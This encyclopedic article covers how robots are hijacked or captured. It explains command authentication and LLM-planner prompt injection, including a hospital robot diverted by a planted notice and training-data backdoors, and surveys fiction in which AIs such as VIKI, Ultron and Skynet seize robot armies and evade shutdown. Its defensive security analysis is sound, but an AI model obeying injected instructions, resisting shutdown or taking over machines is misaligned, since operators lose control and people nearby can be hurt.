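# Robots hijacked or captured by AI, and how control of a machine passes to another agent

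## What it means to control a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under the direction of a computer. To control a robot is to have the power to determine what it does, with or without the right to do so. Authority is the right to give the machine orders, under its design rules or the law. A person, an army or another AI system hijacks a robot by taking control of it without authority. To capture a robot is to take physical possession of it, which may or may not bring control. Novels and films have depicted hijacked and captured robots for decades, and security researchers now take over real ones, often to show a manufacturer which security check its product lacks.

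Control can change hands, rightly or wrongly, because it is a relation between a machine and the source of its commands. In *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, the philosopher of science Winning draws on a criterion that the brain scientist Donald MacKay proposed in 1964. In a control system, the input determines the form of the output without supplying all of the output's energy. Winning adds that the input must bear a systematic relation to the effect. An excavator meets both conditions. Its engine supplies the force, and a short message determines where the bucket goes. The engine isn't tied to one sender, so anyone whose messages the machine accepts has some control of it.

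### From a goal to the motors

Small delivery robots on city pavements are a convenient example of how a robot is controlled. They propel themselves while people monitor them remotely, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. Someone gives the robot a goal, such as taking groceries to a certain door. A planner, the program that breaks the goal into steps, chooses the route and the stops. In some newer robots the planner is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can turn a plain request into a list of actions. A motor controller converts each step into set-points, which are target values for a wheel's speed or a joint's angle, and drives the motors until the measured values match the targets. Sensors send wheel readings back to the motor controller many times a second and camera images back to the planner, which may revise the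 route.

A feedback loop of this kind holds any set-point it receives, whether from the remote driver or an intruder, so where a command enters the chain matters as much as its content. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who joins a robot's internal message network, which does not check who is sending, and publishes a false speed set-point. This bypasses the planner and drives the motor past its safe limits. At the other end of the chain, *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) follows a malicious request typed into the operator's own interface. In the design it models, no component between that interface and the robot independently judges whether the resulting plan is safe, so the request passes through the normal control chain and becomes motion.

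A command channel is any path by which instructions reach a machine. For a robot that relies on a nearby server and a cloud-hosted LLM, Nagaraja and colleagues count six crossings where outside data enter:

- the operator's interface
- the connection to the LLM
- an external camera
- outside information services
- the wireless link to the robot
- the physical surroundings that the robot's own sensors observe

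Feng and colleagues include the servers that send software updates to robots already in use among the channels into a robot. Microphones are also channels, as are the setup ports through which new owners first connect robots to a network. *Not an Accident* (2026) notes that researchers have reported authentication flaws in the Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and internal messaging of commercial humanoids. Some of these channels are designed to carry commands. A camera is meant to supply only information about the robot's surroundings, but a planner that can read may mistake a printed notice for an instruction.

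### When a robot should execute a command

Write *c* for a command, *s* for its sender and *m* for the machine. A sound rule of acceptance is then:

*m* executes *c* only if authenticated(*s*, *c*) ∧ authorised(*s*, *c*, *m*) ∧ fresh(*c*)

The sign ∧ means "and". Authentication establishes who sent the command, and authorisation establishes whether that sender may give it to that machine. A command is fresh if it is new and still current, rather than an old message that someone has resent.

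The rule is a short version of a gate for robots with LLM planners, which *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes. The operator signs a mission with a secret cryptographic key. The gate then rejects any action unless the signature is valid, the mission has not expired or already run, the robot's identity matches the one in the mission, and the action is in the permitted set.

If a robot doesn't authenticate its commands, anyone who can reach its control channel can pose as the operator and control it. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Unauthorized Message* gives the standard remedy for industrial equipment, which is to have devices authenticate every message between a control station and the machinery it controls.

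If a system doesn't check what each sender is authorised to do, someone can misuse a robot without faking their identity. A customer with a genuine account might open the lid of somebody else's delivery robot, or drive it away. Chepuri and Srivastava also consider an attacker who presents one robot's valid permission to another robot. Permission to "move object" allows much more on an industrial arm than on a small service robot, so they include the robot's identity in the signed mission.

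If a robot doesn't check that a message is fresh, an attacker can replay an old one. An eavesdropper could record the driver's real "open the lid" message and transmit it again an hour later, without forging or even deciphering it. The usual defence is to include a single-use number in each message or mission. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that the robot must remember which numbers it has used, because an old permission can become valid again if the robot's memory reverts to an earlier state after a crash.

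Physical safety checks do not establish whether the operator authorised an action. In one of Chepuri and Srivastava's examples, a hospital robot has a signed mission to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and the medicine should go to 103. The route to 103 involves no collision or excess speed, so a safety monitor would pass it, although the operator never authorised the new destination. This kind of attack is called a prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions hidden in what it reads, hears or sees. Across 240 trials, two LLM planners adopted the injected change 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. The rejections follow almost directly from the design, because the gate compares each action with a signed list. How often the planners adopted the change is more informative,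 though the trials used two fairly small models and no moving robot.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) traces many attacks to the same fault, in which content receives authority it should not have. It proposes labelling every input with its source, identity, authorisation level and time.

Authority can also lapse after approval. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues studied this problem in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), using a simulated 30-tonne excavator. In 552 command-level attack cases, a gate that rechecked everything at dispatch let no unauthorised commands through. Another gate, which made its full check at approval and afterwards checked only that the permission was genuine, unexpired and unused, let 120 through.

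The team then removed one check at a time from the full gate. Removing the freshness check let 72 attack cases succeed again. Removing any one of source labels, revocation, or the tie between an approval and one exact motion let 48 succeed, and removing scope let 24 succeed. Each type of attack had 24 variants, so these counts mostly reflect how many types the team wrote against each check and are a poor guide to which check matters most. They do show that the remaining checks never fully made up for the one removed.

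When an operator withdraws a moving machine's authority to act, the machine takes time to stop, even if the operator acts promptly. In a simulation, the operator closed a dumping site while the bucket was emptying. A gate that checked for permission only when the command was dispatched let up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil fall there. Rechecking every hundredth of a second cut the maximum to 0.33 cubic metres, including soil already in the air.

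The acceptance rule checks credentials, so a thief with the driver's password passes as the driver, and an authorised operator can still sign a harmful mission. The rule also works only if the checking software is intact. An intruder with root access, which is unrestricted power over a computer's software, can delete the check. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a program or AI model that a chosen trigger sets off. Feng and colleagues describe one that enters a robot's AI model through tampered training data and stays inactive until the robot meets a particular scene, so the attacker doesn't need to send a forged command.

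### The owner, the maker, the driver and the thief

Suppose a grocery company buys a delivery robot from its maker and employs a remote driver to watch over it. A thief then lifts the robot into a van. Ownership, possession, authority and control now lie with different parties.

| Party | Owns the robot | Has it physically | Has authority over it | Has control of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery company | Yes | Not since the theft | Yes, and may delegate it | Through its staff and software |
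| Maker | No, after the sale | No | Only for agreed maintenance | Yes, through software updates |
| Remote driver | No | No | During a shift, for assigned robots | While the link works |
| Thief | No | Yes | No | Only if the robot accepts the thief's commands |

The maker's row is unusual because the maker keeps a large share of control after selling the machine to the company. The maker's servers can still replace the software that determines how the machine behaves, though the sale contract may authorise only a little of this control.

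The driver's authority to control the robot ends with the shift. Passing the robot to a colleague at that point is a handover, a deliberate and authorised transfer of control. Steering it home for private use would be hijacking, even though the driver would still pass every authentication check.

In security terms, an operator is the person or system with authority to command a machine at a given time. Under Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, the business normally counts as the operator of a delivery robot for traffic law, but an employee who controls the robot outside the scope of the job becomes the operator instead and takes on liability for traffic offences. A customer who only requests a delivery does not become the operator. Iowa Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* treats possession and control as separate. It requires that a human agent of the business be able to steer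 the robot remotely, and that the robot display the business's name and a unique number for whoever finds it on the pavement.

A thief who takes a robot that locks its wheels and rejects unknown senders has captured it but does not control it. If the robot's setup port accepts anyone within reach, the thief can hijack it too. A stranger on another continent who breaks into the maker's servers can hijack the same robot without touching it.

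### Lockout, fleets and worms

A lockout is a state in which the rightful operator can no longer command the machine. It can happen without a hijacker. For example, a thief who snaps off a robot's antenna locks out its operator but does not gain control of the robot.

Lockouts differ in how long they last. MITRE's *Denial of Control* (2020) covers temporary lockouts, during which the equipment may keep running. In Dallas in 2017, for example, staff at the emergency management headquarters could not switch off the city's sirens during a false alarm. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) covers lockouts that persist after the interference has stopped. The European Space Agency's similar catalogue for spacecraft includes *Permanent loss to telecommand satellite* (2022), which distinguishes lockout from hijacking. The owner permanently loses command, and the attacker may or may not have gained it.

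A fail-safe is a preset safe action that a robot takes when something goes wrong, such as stopping when its link drops. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that without one, a robot whose link an attacker has jammed may keep carrying out its last action indefinitely.

Most delivery robots belong to a fleet, a group of machines that one company's servers manage. An intruder who takes control of those servers may reach every robot in the fleet. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one machine to the next without human help, so it does not need a central server.

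The sender of a command can also be an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. The agent may be the robot's rightful operator or an intruder, and the acceptance rule applies to it as it does to a person.

### Hijacked, broken or disobedient

Suppose the grocery robot leaves the pavement and rolls into traffic. If a wheel sensor failed and nobody chose the turn, the robot malfunctioned. If someone without authority chose the turn, the robot was hijacked. If the robot's own planner produced the turn against the driver's orders, the robot disobeyed, and the driver lost control without any outsider gaining it.

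Feng and colleagues describe a conventional division in engineering between safety, which deals with random faults, and security, which deals with deliberate attacks. A newer field, behavioural safety, covers hazards that arise from a machine's own decisions when no component has failed.

Many robots carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A stray reflection or an attacker's laser can make the sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there, causing the robot to brake hard. The two cases can look identical to a bystander. The attacker has sent no command in the usual sense, but has determined what the robot did, and so has briefly had a crude sort of control over it.

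Prompt injection makes hijacking hard to distinguish from disobedience. When a robot's planner follows a forged notice, the robot appears to its operator to be ignoring orders. One useful test is to ask what the robot would have done without the outsider's interference. If it would have kept to its route, the detour is hijacking. If it would have left the route anyway, the cause lies in the planner or in a fault.

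Investigators need records to apply that test after an accident, but in the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, no component keeps logs that would reveal tampering. Investigators could not tell whether an operator's instruction, the LLM's plan, a sensor reading or network interference had put the robot in the road. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate links each record to the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later one. The gate also periodically signs the latest link or stores it elsewhere, because an intruder could otherwise replace the whole log.

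## Robots seized by a signal or a virus in fiction

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a red light glows in a household robot's chest when the manufacturer's central computer is controlling it. Real investigators rarely have such a clear sign of who is in control. The light also distinguishes the film from older stories in which robots rebel by their own choice, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot".

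Many later stories treat robots as tools under someone else's control. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* mentions a comic in which the space pilot Dan Dare faces hordes of "Selektrobots" commanded by his enemy, the Mekon. The robots in such plots have no hostility of their own. A central computer commands them all, hostile software spreads among them, or an AI takes over their bodies. The heroes usually look for one thing to destroy that will stop every machine at once.

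### One computer that commands every unit

The film *I, Robot* takes its title from a book by Isaac Asimov and uses his Three Laws of Robotics, but little of the plot is his. Under the Laws, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. In Chicago in 2035, a company called U.S. Robotics sells a humanoid servant, the NS-5, which has a permanent link to headquarters. The company's central AI, VIKI, uses the link to reprogram the NS-5s so that they can ignore the Laws when a human resists them. They destroy the older robots, attack the police and impose a curfew on American cities. Mind Matters' *I, Robot Review, Part 3* describes a scene in which Susan Calvin, a scientist at the company, loses control of her own robot and it keeps her from leaving home.

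VIKI can command the NS-5 robots without a stolen password because it already runs the server they trust. Even if an NS-5 authenticated each message, VIKI's would pass. The robot cannot check whether the manufacturer's computer is allowed to give a particular order to a machine that a family has bought. VIKI cannot command the older models or Sonny, a prototype whose designer left out the link. Some of the older models help the detective, Del Spooner, escape.

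VIKI justifies the seizure by claiming that humans will destroy themselves unless someone restrains them. Asimov had used a gentler version of the idea in "The Evitable Conflict", where computers that manage the world economy put humanity as a whole ahead of individuals. Mind Matters objects that humanity's fitness to survive is too subjective for a machine to judge, and that such a conclusion would reflect the programmer's faults. The seizure depends less on VIKI's motive than on its link to the robots. A thief who took VIKI's place could have used the same link to send every NS-5 out to steal.

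Spooner ends the revolt by injecting VIKI's core with nanites, microscopic robots meant to destroy faulty machines. Every NS-5 immediately returns to normal. This is hard to reconcile with the reprogramming, since a change stored in each robot should outlast the computer that sent it. The ending makes sense only if VIKI was overriding the robots continuously. The humans in the film still seem to distrust the NS-5s, because they put them all into storage.

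In *Star Wars: Episode I – The Phantom Menace* (1999), the Trade Federation, a commercial power with its own army, invades the planet Naboo with battle droids that it commands from a ship in orbit. Naboo's allies cannot beat the droids on the ground, so its pilots attack the ship. Nine-year-old Anakin Skywalker accidentally enters the battle in a fighter on autopilot and destroys the ship from inside. This shuts down the droids in the middle of the fighting, without anyone hijacking them.

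The defenders have cut off the droids from their rightful operator without gaining control themselves. Stopping when the link drops is a sensible fail-safe for a delivery robot, but in an army it lets the enemy switch off every soldier. The plot also works only if the Federation has no second transmitter. By the time of the battle, it has withdrawn all but one of the ships in its blockade.

### A hub built to keep hijackers out

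Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands ...", published in the American magazine Astounding in 1947, also has a central controller and explains much better why anyone would build one. Small black robots called humanoids open a shop in the town of Two Rivers. One of them tells Underhill, who sells clumsier androids, that all the units are "controlled and powered from Humanoid Central" on the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away.

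The humanoids' link to Central depends on an imaginary force, rhodomagnetism. Its waves arrive instantly and pass through almost all ordinary matter. Their effect is inversely proportional to distance, not to its square, so at ten times the distance it is a tenth as strong rather than a hundredth. Williamson has removed the delay, the obstructions and much of the fading that would hamper a real controller. The humanoids' power comes over the same beams, so a unit cut off from Central should stop.

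Sledge, the old man who invented the humanoids, explains his reasons late in the story, which Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time* reprints. Earlier robots had their own control circuits and batteries, which left them "exposed to human tampering". Politicians and military adventurers wanted unrestricted robots to loot other planets. To prevent hijacking, Sledge put a single mind in one protected place and gave it a Prime Directive that nobody could alter: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

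The defence also locks out Sledge, its maker, even though no one has hijacked the humanoids, because it works as he designed it. The humanoids take guarding people so seriously that they forbid driving, most sports and scientific research, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. When Sledge enters the tower to change the Directive, they overpower him. He had built in an order that they must never touch him unless he asked, but he had ranked the Directive above it.

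The humanoids don't need to break into anything in Two Rivers either. They offer free trials, ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service, and take over the bank and the police department job by job. Underhill's androids still obey anyone who speaks slowly and at the right pitch, without checking who is speaking, but the humanoids have no reason to hijack them because nobody wants them any more.

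Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the novelette as a reply to Asimov, whose helpful robots the magazine's readers already knew. In this reading, Williamson kept the robots' benevolence but treated it as a threat. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* also places the threat in the robots' eagerness to help. Both readings fit, but Sledge's loss of control depends just as much on his decision to let nobody, including himself, revise the robots' orders.

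Sledge's last plan is to attack Central, the hub. He and Underhill build a device to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV, and Sledge tells Underhill to watch some humanoids working across the alley and say when they stop. The humanoids keep working, because they had shielded Central after studying an earlier assassin's equipment. They had known about the device all along and let Sledge finish it because they wanted it as a source of power.

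### Networks that carry an infection

In the 2003 miniseries *Battlestar Galactica*, robots use hostile code to disable crewed warships. The Cylons, machines that humans once built and then fought, return after a 40-year armistice and destroy twelve human worlds with nuclear weapons. Before the attack, Number Six, a Cylon who looks like a woman, seduces the defence scientist Gaius Baltar, obtains access codes under cover of bidding for a contract, and plants the code in a navigation program that the fleet uses. When the Cylons attack, ships and fighters running the program lose power, and the Cylons shoot them as they drift. The Cylons lock the crews out of their ships but never steer the ships themselves.

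The *Galactica*, an old ship about to become a museum, survives because its commander, William Adama, has never allowed its computers to be networked. Its modern fighters shut down like everyone else's. The remaining pilots fly antique fighters from the museum display, which are too old to run the infected program.

Isolating the ship's computers from one another limits what the crew can do with them. In the 2005 episode "Scattered", the *Galactica* loses the rest of its fleet, and the acting commander, Saul Tigh, defies Adama's standing orders and networks the computers to work out where the other ships have gone. Cylon software gets in during the few minutes they are connected. It hides in the ship's systems and causes trouble again several episodes later, in "Flight of the Phoenix". In that episode the crew has a Cylon prisoner send a virus to the attacking Cylon fighters, which are as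 badly protected as the humans' systems were, and the fighters shut down.

In these plots, any computer that connects to an infected one catches the infection. A real machine that checks its commands can refuse them. The miniseries is more realistic about how the infection starts, because an insider with genuine credentials plants the code. Isolating a ship doesn't remove insiders, and a Cylon sleeper agent in the *Galactica*'s crew later blows up its water tanks with explosives she carried there by hand.

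In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, a 2017 game from the Dutch studio Guerrilla, the industrialist Ted Faro sells combat robots in the 2060s. They can take over enemy machines, build more of their own kind and burn plants and animals as emergency fuel. When a fault cuts one swarm off from its chain of command, it keeps replicating and feeding, and any army that sends robots against it risks having them taken over and added to the swarm.

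The swarm's makers can't stop it without getting past its encryption. Faro made Sledge's mistake for commercial reasons, leaving no way in because customers wanted weapons that no enemy could break into. Breaking the code will take decades, but the swarm will strip the Earth of life in little more than a year. The scientist Elisabet Sobeck therefore builds an AI, GAIA, to carry on after everyone is dead. GAIA eventually breaks the code, broadcasts a shutdown order from a network of towers and starts life again.

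The player's character, Aloy, lives nearly a thousand years later among robots shaped like animals. She salvages a part from one of Faro's machines, which lets her creep up to a grazing robot and, after a few seconds within arm's reach, make it carry her. The robot doesn't check who is holding the part. This depiction of control through physical access is more realistic than most of the genre, though one salvaged part would be unlikely to work on machines that a different designer built centuries later.

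### An AI that moves into a robot army

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark owns the Iron Legion, a squad of pilotless flying armoured robots directed by JARVIS, the AI that runs his household. Stark and the physicist Bruce Banner are trying to create a peacekeeping AI called Ultron when it wakes unexpectedly. Ultron overpowers JARVIS, takes control of the Legion and assembles its first body from damaged parts. It later builds hundreds more bodies in an Eastern European factory.

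Ultron doesn't have to break in from outside, because Stark created it on the network that commands the robots. The Iron Legion is vulnerable because it obeys whichever AI occupies JARVIS's position. To prevent the takeover, Stark would have needed some check in the robots themselves, or at least a second system that could withdraw JARVIS's authority once JARVIS stopped answering.

At first, destroying Ultron's body doesn't stop Ultron, who escapes over the internet into another one. The Avengers win only after Vision, an artificial being who joins them, blocks that escape. They still have to destroy the robots one at a time, and Vision finds the last one in a wood. JARVIS, meanwhile, has survived by scattering itself across the internet, where it keeps changing the nuclear launch codes faster than Ultron can obtain them. Changing credentials after a break-in is ordinary security practice,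 but characters in these stories seldom do it.

The film treats the internet as a place through which a mind can travel and robots as empty bodies it can occupy. In reality, software moves between computers by being copied, and a copy runs only where there is enough memory and processing power. A large AI could not run on a robot's small onboard computer. It could send the robot orders from elsewhere, but it would then depend on a link that somebody could cut.

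In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites as a serious treatment of the robot war, an AI named Archos infects the world's robots and other machines and directs them against people. The survivors fight their way to its hiding place, believing that killing it will end the war.

### Whether one destroyed hub would free every robot

A story with thousands of hijacked robots needs an ending that a few characters can bring about, and a single hub provides one. For its destruction to free all the robots at once, four things would have to be true:

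- the robots depend on a continuous stream of commands
- the hub has left no lasting change in them
- no copy of the hub, and no other sender, can reach them
- what they do when the commands stop is harmless

*The Phantom Menace* meets all four conditions, so its ending is coherent even if the Federation's droids are poorly engineered. The droids are hardly free, though, since they fall over. *I, Robot* meets the second condition only if VIKI's reprogramming was never stored in the robots. *Age of Ultron* fails the first and third because each robot body can act for itself and Ultron can move between them.

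Wilson's sequel, *Robogenesis* (2014), reverses the victory of his first book by revealing that Archos had spread pieces of its code around the world before the survivors reached it. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the heroes race to destroy the core of Skynet, a military AI. The final twist is that Skynet has no core, because its software is already running on ordinary computers all over the world.

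Films give too little attention to what a machine does after it loses its controller. It might stop, go home, resume its owner's orders or continue with whatever it was doing. Without a fail-safe, a hijacked excavator might keep digging after the hijacker's computer shut down, but stopping can also be dangerous if the machine is flying.

Williamson's story raises a different objection. Sledge may well have been right that the humanoids would stop if Central did, but he was wrong to think he could reach it. If every unit depends on one place, the controller has every reason to defend that place first, and Central had already survived several attacks and learned from at least one.

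A single shutdown command can also stop a whole robot force that has no central controller. In *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), the third *Star Wars* prequel, one order from the droids' own side shuts down their armies across the galaxy after their leaders are dead. In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, Faro's swarm has no central mind either, but one broadcast stops every machine in it because they all accept the same shutdown code. The drawback is that the broadcast system can also be used to reactivate the swarm. HADES, a part of GAIA's system that has broken away, tries to do this with one of the towers that sent the shutdown code, and Aloy has to destroy HADES before the signal gets through.

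## Captured robots with minds of their own in fiction

The battle droids of *The Phantom Menace* have no loyalties, so it hardly matters what happens inside them when their control signal stops. Other stories give the captured or hijacked robot memories, opinions and attachments. Such a robot may come to want what its new controller wants, in which case the same agent has changed sides, or it may keep its own wishes while another agent moves its body. The difference affects whom the other characters blame for the robot's actions and whether anyone is left to rescue.

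### Enemies turned into bodyguards

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the human resistance of 2029 captures a T-800, one of the humanoid killing machines that Skynet sends against people. The resistance reprograms it and sends it back in time to protect the resistance's leader, John Connor, as a boy. The machine has to obey John, who discovers this when he tells it to stand on one leg. He soon orders it not to kill anyone, so it shoots people in the legs instead. Skynet never gave up its authority over the machine, so the resistance has hijacked it as well as captured it.

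In a scene that director James Cameron cut from the cinema release of *Terminator 2*, John and his mother, Sarah, take the chip out of the Terminator's head and reset a switch from "read only" so that it can learn. Yaeger, the film's technical adviser, suggests in *T2 and Technology* that Skynet limits its soldiers' learning because a self-aware soldier might start to value its own survival and turn on its maker. He adds that the switch might be physical so that a software virus can't flip it. That would stop a hijacker who has only a data link, but not someone who can handle the chip directly, as John and Sarah do.

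At the end of *Terminator 2*, John orders the T-800 to stay with him. According to Wikipedia's article on the film, the T-800 instead persuades him that its chip must be destroyed so it can't become a foundation for Skynet, and Sarah lowers the robot into molten steel. The T-800 may have refused because it had acquired a will of its own, but the mission the resistance installed could explain the refusal just as well, since destroying the chip should also prevent the war that threatens John.

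The second film doesn't show what its T-800 was like before its capture, but *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) describes its own machine's past. The T-850, a similar model, tells the adult John that it killed him in 2032, and that his future wife, Kate Brewster, then had it captured and reprogrammed. It takes orders from her, not him. It remembers the killing and feels no remorse. The reprogramming changed its loyalty but left its memory intact, so it is fair to say that the same agent changed sides, although nobody gave it a reason to.

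K-2SO, in the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* (2016), is a security droid that once belonged to the Galactic Empire and has been reprogrammed to serve the rebels. The rebel spy Cassian Andor, who flies with him, explains that the droid's habit of saying whatever he thinks is a side effect of the reprogramming. K-2SO complains about his orders, gives unwelcome odds of failure and dies holding off Imperial soldiers so that his friends can finish their work. His appearance also helps the rebels, because Imperial guards assume he is on their side and let him pass.

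In the second season of the series *Andor* (2025), K-2SO is one of the droids that the Empire sends against a crowd of protesters on the planet Ghorman, and the rebels salvage his wrecked body afterwards. Nothing suggests that he objected to the massacre. His warmth towards Cassian may be real, but it began after the rebels had reprogrammed him, and there is little earlier personality to compare it with.

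### Robots that fight an override

The villain of *Terminator 3* is the T-X, a newer Skynet machine that can control other machines by injecting them with microscopic devices. The T-X takes control of the T-850 this way and sends it to kill John Connor. The T-850 warns John that its processor is intact but that it can't control its other functions. When John tells it that it is about to fail its mission, it stops with its fist raised, smashes a car instead of him and shuts itself down.

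The mission that John appeals to is the one that Kate installed after the capture, so although the T-850 seems to be defending its true self against an intruder, the conflict is between two reprogrammings. The resistance's version has a better claim to be the machine's own only because it is older and still occupies the processor. After a restart the T-850 is back on John's side, and the film barely explains what happened to the T-X's changes.

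The robot's inner conflict is clearer in Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017), because the robot tells the story. The robot is a SecUnit, a guard made from machine parts and cloned human tissue, and a company rents it to survey teams. It privately calls itself Murderbot. A governor module in each SecUnit punishes disobedience with severe pain, but Murderbot has secretly disabled its own and spends its free time watching serials. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) treats the module as one of the ways corporations own minds in this world, where some humans inherit their indentures.

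The Frumious Consortium's *All Systems Red by Martha Wells* (2021) calls the module a sort of corporate version of Asimov's Laws, but Asimov ranked human life above obedience and the company reverses that order. In Wells's short story "Compulsory", a mine worker is falling to her death, and the system in charge orders Murderbot to stay where it is because a rescue robot is coming, though it will arrive too late. Murderbot saves her only because its module no longer works.

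GrayCris, a rival survey team, is secretly removing alien relics. One of its SecUnits forces a combat override module into the port in Murderbot's neck, and the module starts copying software that will make Murderbot kill the scientists it is guarding. In the 2025 television version, according to Theme Ontology's *murderbot1x04 story*, Murderbot tells the scientists to kill it first. When they hesitate, it takes a gun from their leader, Mensah, and shoots itself. Winter Is Coming's *Who is controlling the rogue SecUnits in Murderbot?* confirms that the scene comes from the novella. In the novella, the scientists remove the module before the copying finishes, and Murderbot recovers.

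Neither Murderbot nor the T-850 can expel its hijacker, so each uses its last moments of control to disable its own body. This defence works only if the takeover is slow or incomplete. Once the override had finished, Murderbot would have been what the novella calls a "gun puppet".

Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, explain why a robot might still be able to resist control. They distinguish between thinking of an action, wanting to do it, and doing it. A governor could be built into the robot's thinking so that forbidden actions never occur to the robot, or it could work alongside the robot's decision-making and veto some of the results. Wells's modules mostly work in the second way, so a robot under one can want one thing while doing another.

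Their best example is a ComfortUnit, a sex robot, in the sequel *Artificial Condition* (2018). Its module works, and its owner, Tlacey, makes it negotiate with Murderbot on her behalf. Tlacey knows that it wants to kill her. It sends Murderbot a package of hostile software, in which Murderbot later finds a short plea for help. Slocombe and Dennis find it odd that the module stops the ComfortUnit from attacking its owner but lets it recruit somebody who might.

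Murderbot's own past is harder to classify. It once killed 57 people at a mine called Ganaka Pit, and the company wiped most of its memory of the event. Murderbot did not know whether it had chosen to kill them, and it disabled its new governor so that it could never happen again. In *Artificial Condition* it learns that a rival mine had planted malicious software to stop the hauling robots and delay a shipment. The software spread to everything that could move, and the SecUnits attacked one another as well as the humans. Murderbot had not changed sides, but it had lost control of itself, and the saboteurs were not controlling it either.

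### A call that outranks the crew

In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Brothers" (1990), the starship *Enterprise* is taking a critically ill child to hospital when Data, its android second officer, stops talking mid-sentence. He goes to the bridge and cuts off its life support, forcing everyone else to leave. He then imitates Captain Picard's voice to give the computer orders and locks the crew out of the ship's controls with a long code. Force fields protect him on his way to the transporter, and he beams down to a planet.

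Data's maker, Noonian Soong, is waiting there and restores him. Data remembers nothing after the broken-off sentence. According to TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, Soong had summoned him with a homing device and dismisses his anxious request to contact the ship. The signal also brings Data's murderous brother, Lore. Soong did not know Lore was functional.

The signal sets off a backdoor that Soong had built into both androids, and it overrides Data's oath to Starfleet and every order from Picard. Soong supplies only the goal, and may not even know that Data is aboard a starship. Data uses his own abilities and his knowledge of the *Enterprise*'s systems to seize the ship, while the part of him that would have objected is absent. He can't resist as Murderbot does because he isn't aware that anything is happening.

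The ship's computer makes a more ordinary mistake by treating a voice as proof of identity. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, DeCandido (2012) argues that the computer should be able to tell a living speaker from a mechanical one. One reader replies that a microphone receives only sound waves. Another says that if the computer can't tell the difference, the crew shouldn't rely on voices for security. The second reader is right, and speech can mislead real robots too.

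### A ruler with a secret way in

In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), Anaander Mianaai rules an interstellar empire, the Radch, through many cloned bodies that share one mind. That mind has split into factions, and Liptak writes in *Ancillary Interview* that they have begun to fight one another for control. Mianaai has secret access to the AIs that run the empire's warships and can make them obey. Even a ship that checked the ruler's identity perfectly would accept orders from either faction, because both are Mianaai.

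The narrator of Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* was once *Justice of Toren*, a troop carrier whose mind also controlled human bodies. Its ruler, Anaander Mianaai, has many bodies split into rival factions, one of which has secretly tampered with the ship's mind. When Mianaai orders the ship to shoot Lieutenant Awn, an officer it loves, it obeys, then shoots the Mianaai body that gave the order. The ship is soon destroyed with everyone aboard except one of its bodies, which calls itself Breq and sets out to kill Mianaai.

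The body of the narrator, Breq, didn't originally belong to the ship. Ships of the Radch operate through ancillaries, captured humans with implants that have overwritten their own minds. Breq is both a victim of hijacking and the occupant of a hijacked body. Breq is confident that the woman who had the body before is gone, but an occupant comfortable in the body might say this even if it weren't true.

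The *Strange Horizons* review of the novel highlights Breq's troubled uncertainty about whether this one surviving body is the same person as the ship. In an interview with Orbit Books, Leckie says that telling the whole story through one body would have made it seem more separate from the ship than it was. Breq keeps the ship's memories and its love for Awn but has lost its thousands of eyes. If memory and attachment make an agent the same, Breq is still *Justice of Toren*. Radchaai law avoids the question by treating ships as equipment. According to *The Politics of Justice* (2016), some characters therefore see Breq as a tool that has gone mad and acquired a will. To them, the ship malfunctioned when it shot Mianaai.

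In the last book of the trilogy, *Ancillary Mercy* (2015), Breq and her allies free AIs from the control of the ruler, Mianaai, instead of giving that control to a better ruler. Mianaai's own remedy for disloyal AIs she can no longer control is to replace them. A reader points out in File 770's *Little Orphan Ancillary* that she had planned to replace the AIs of the local space station and the ships with spare ones.

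### Rewriting or destroying the geth heretics

The geth of the *Mass Effect* games are networked programs that occupy robot bodies and make decisions together. In *Mass Effect 2* (2010), a faction that the other geth call heretics has joined the Reapers, ancient machines that periodically wipe out advanced civilisations. The heretics have made a virus that would make all geth agree with them. Legion, a robot body that houses more than a thousand geth programs, asks the player's character, Commander Shepard, to help stop them. Shepard can blow up the heretics' station or release a reversed version of the virus that makes the heretics agree with the other geth.

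Legion explains that the virus introduces a tiny arithmetical error. A calculation that should give 1.33382 gives 1.33381, and the difference changes every conclusion that depends on it. The heretics would keep their memories and still reason for themselves, but they would reach a different answer and believe that they had worked it out. No outside agent would be using their bodies, so by that test they would have changed sides, though without hearing an argument.

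Legion's own programs are almost evenly divided over whether to rewrite or destroy the heretics, so Legion leaves the choice to Shepard. Rewriting would keep the heretics alive but do to them what they had planned to do to the other geth, while destroying them would leave their beliefs unchanged but kill them for holding those beliefs. Legion warns Shepard against judging geth by human standards. The warning is reasonable, because programs that routinely merge and share memories may not value a separate, unaltered self as much as people do. But nobody asks the heretics which outcome they would prefer, even though theirs is the view that matters here.

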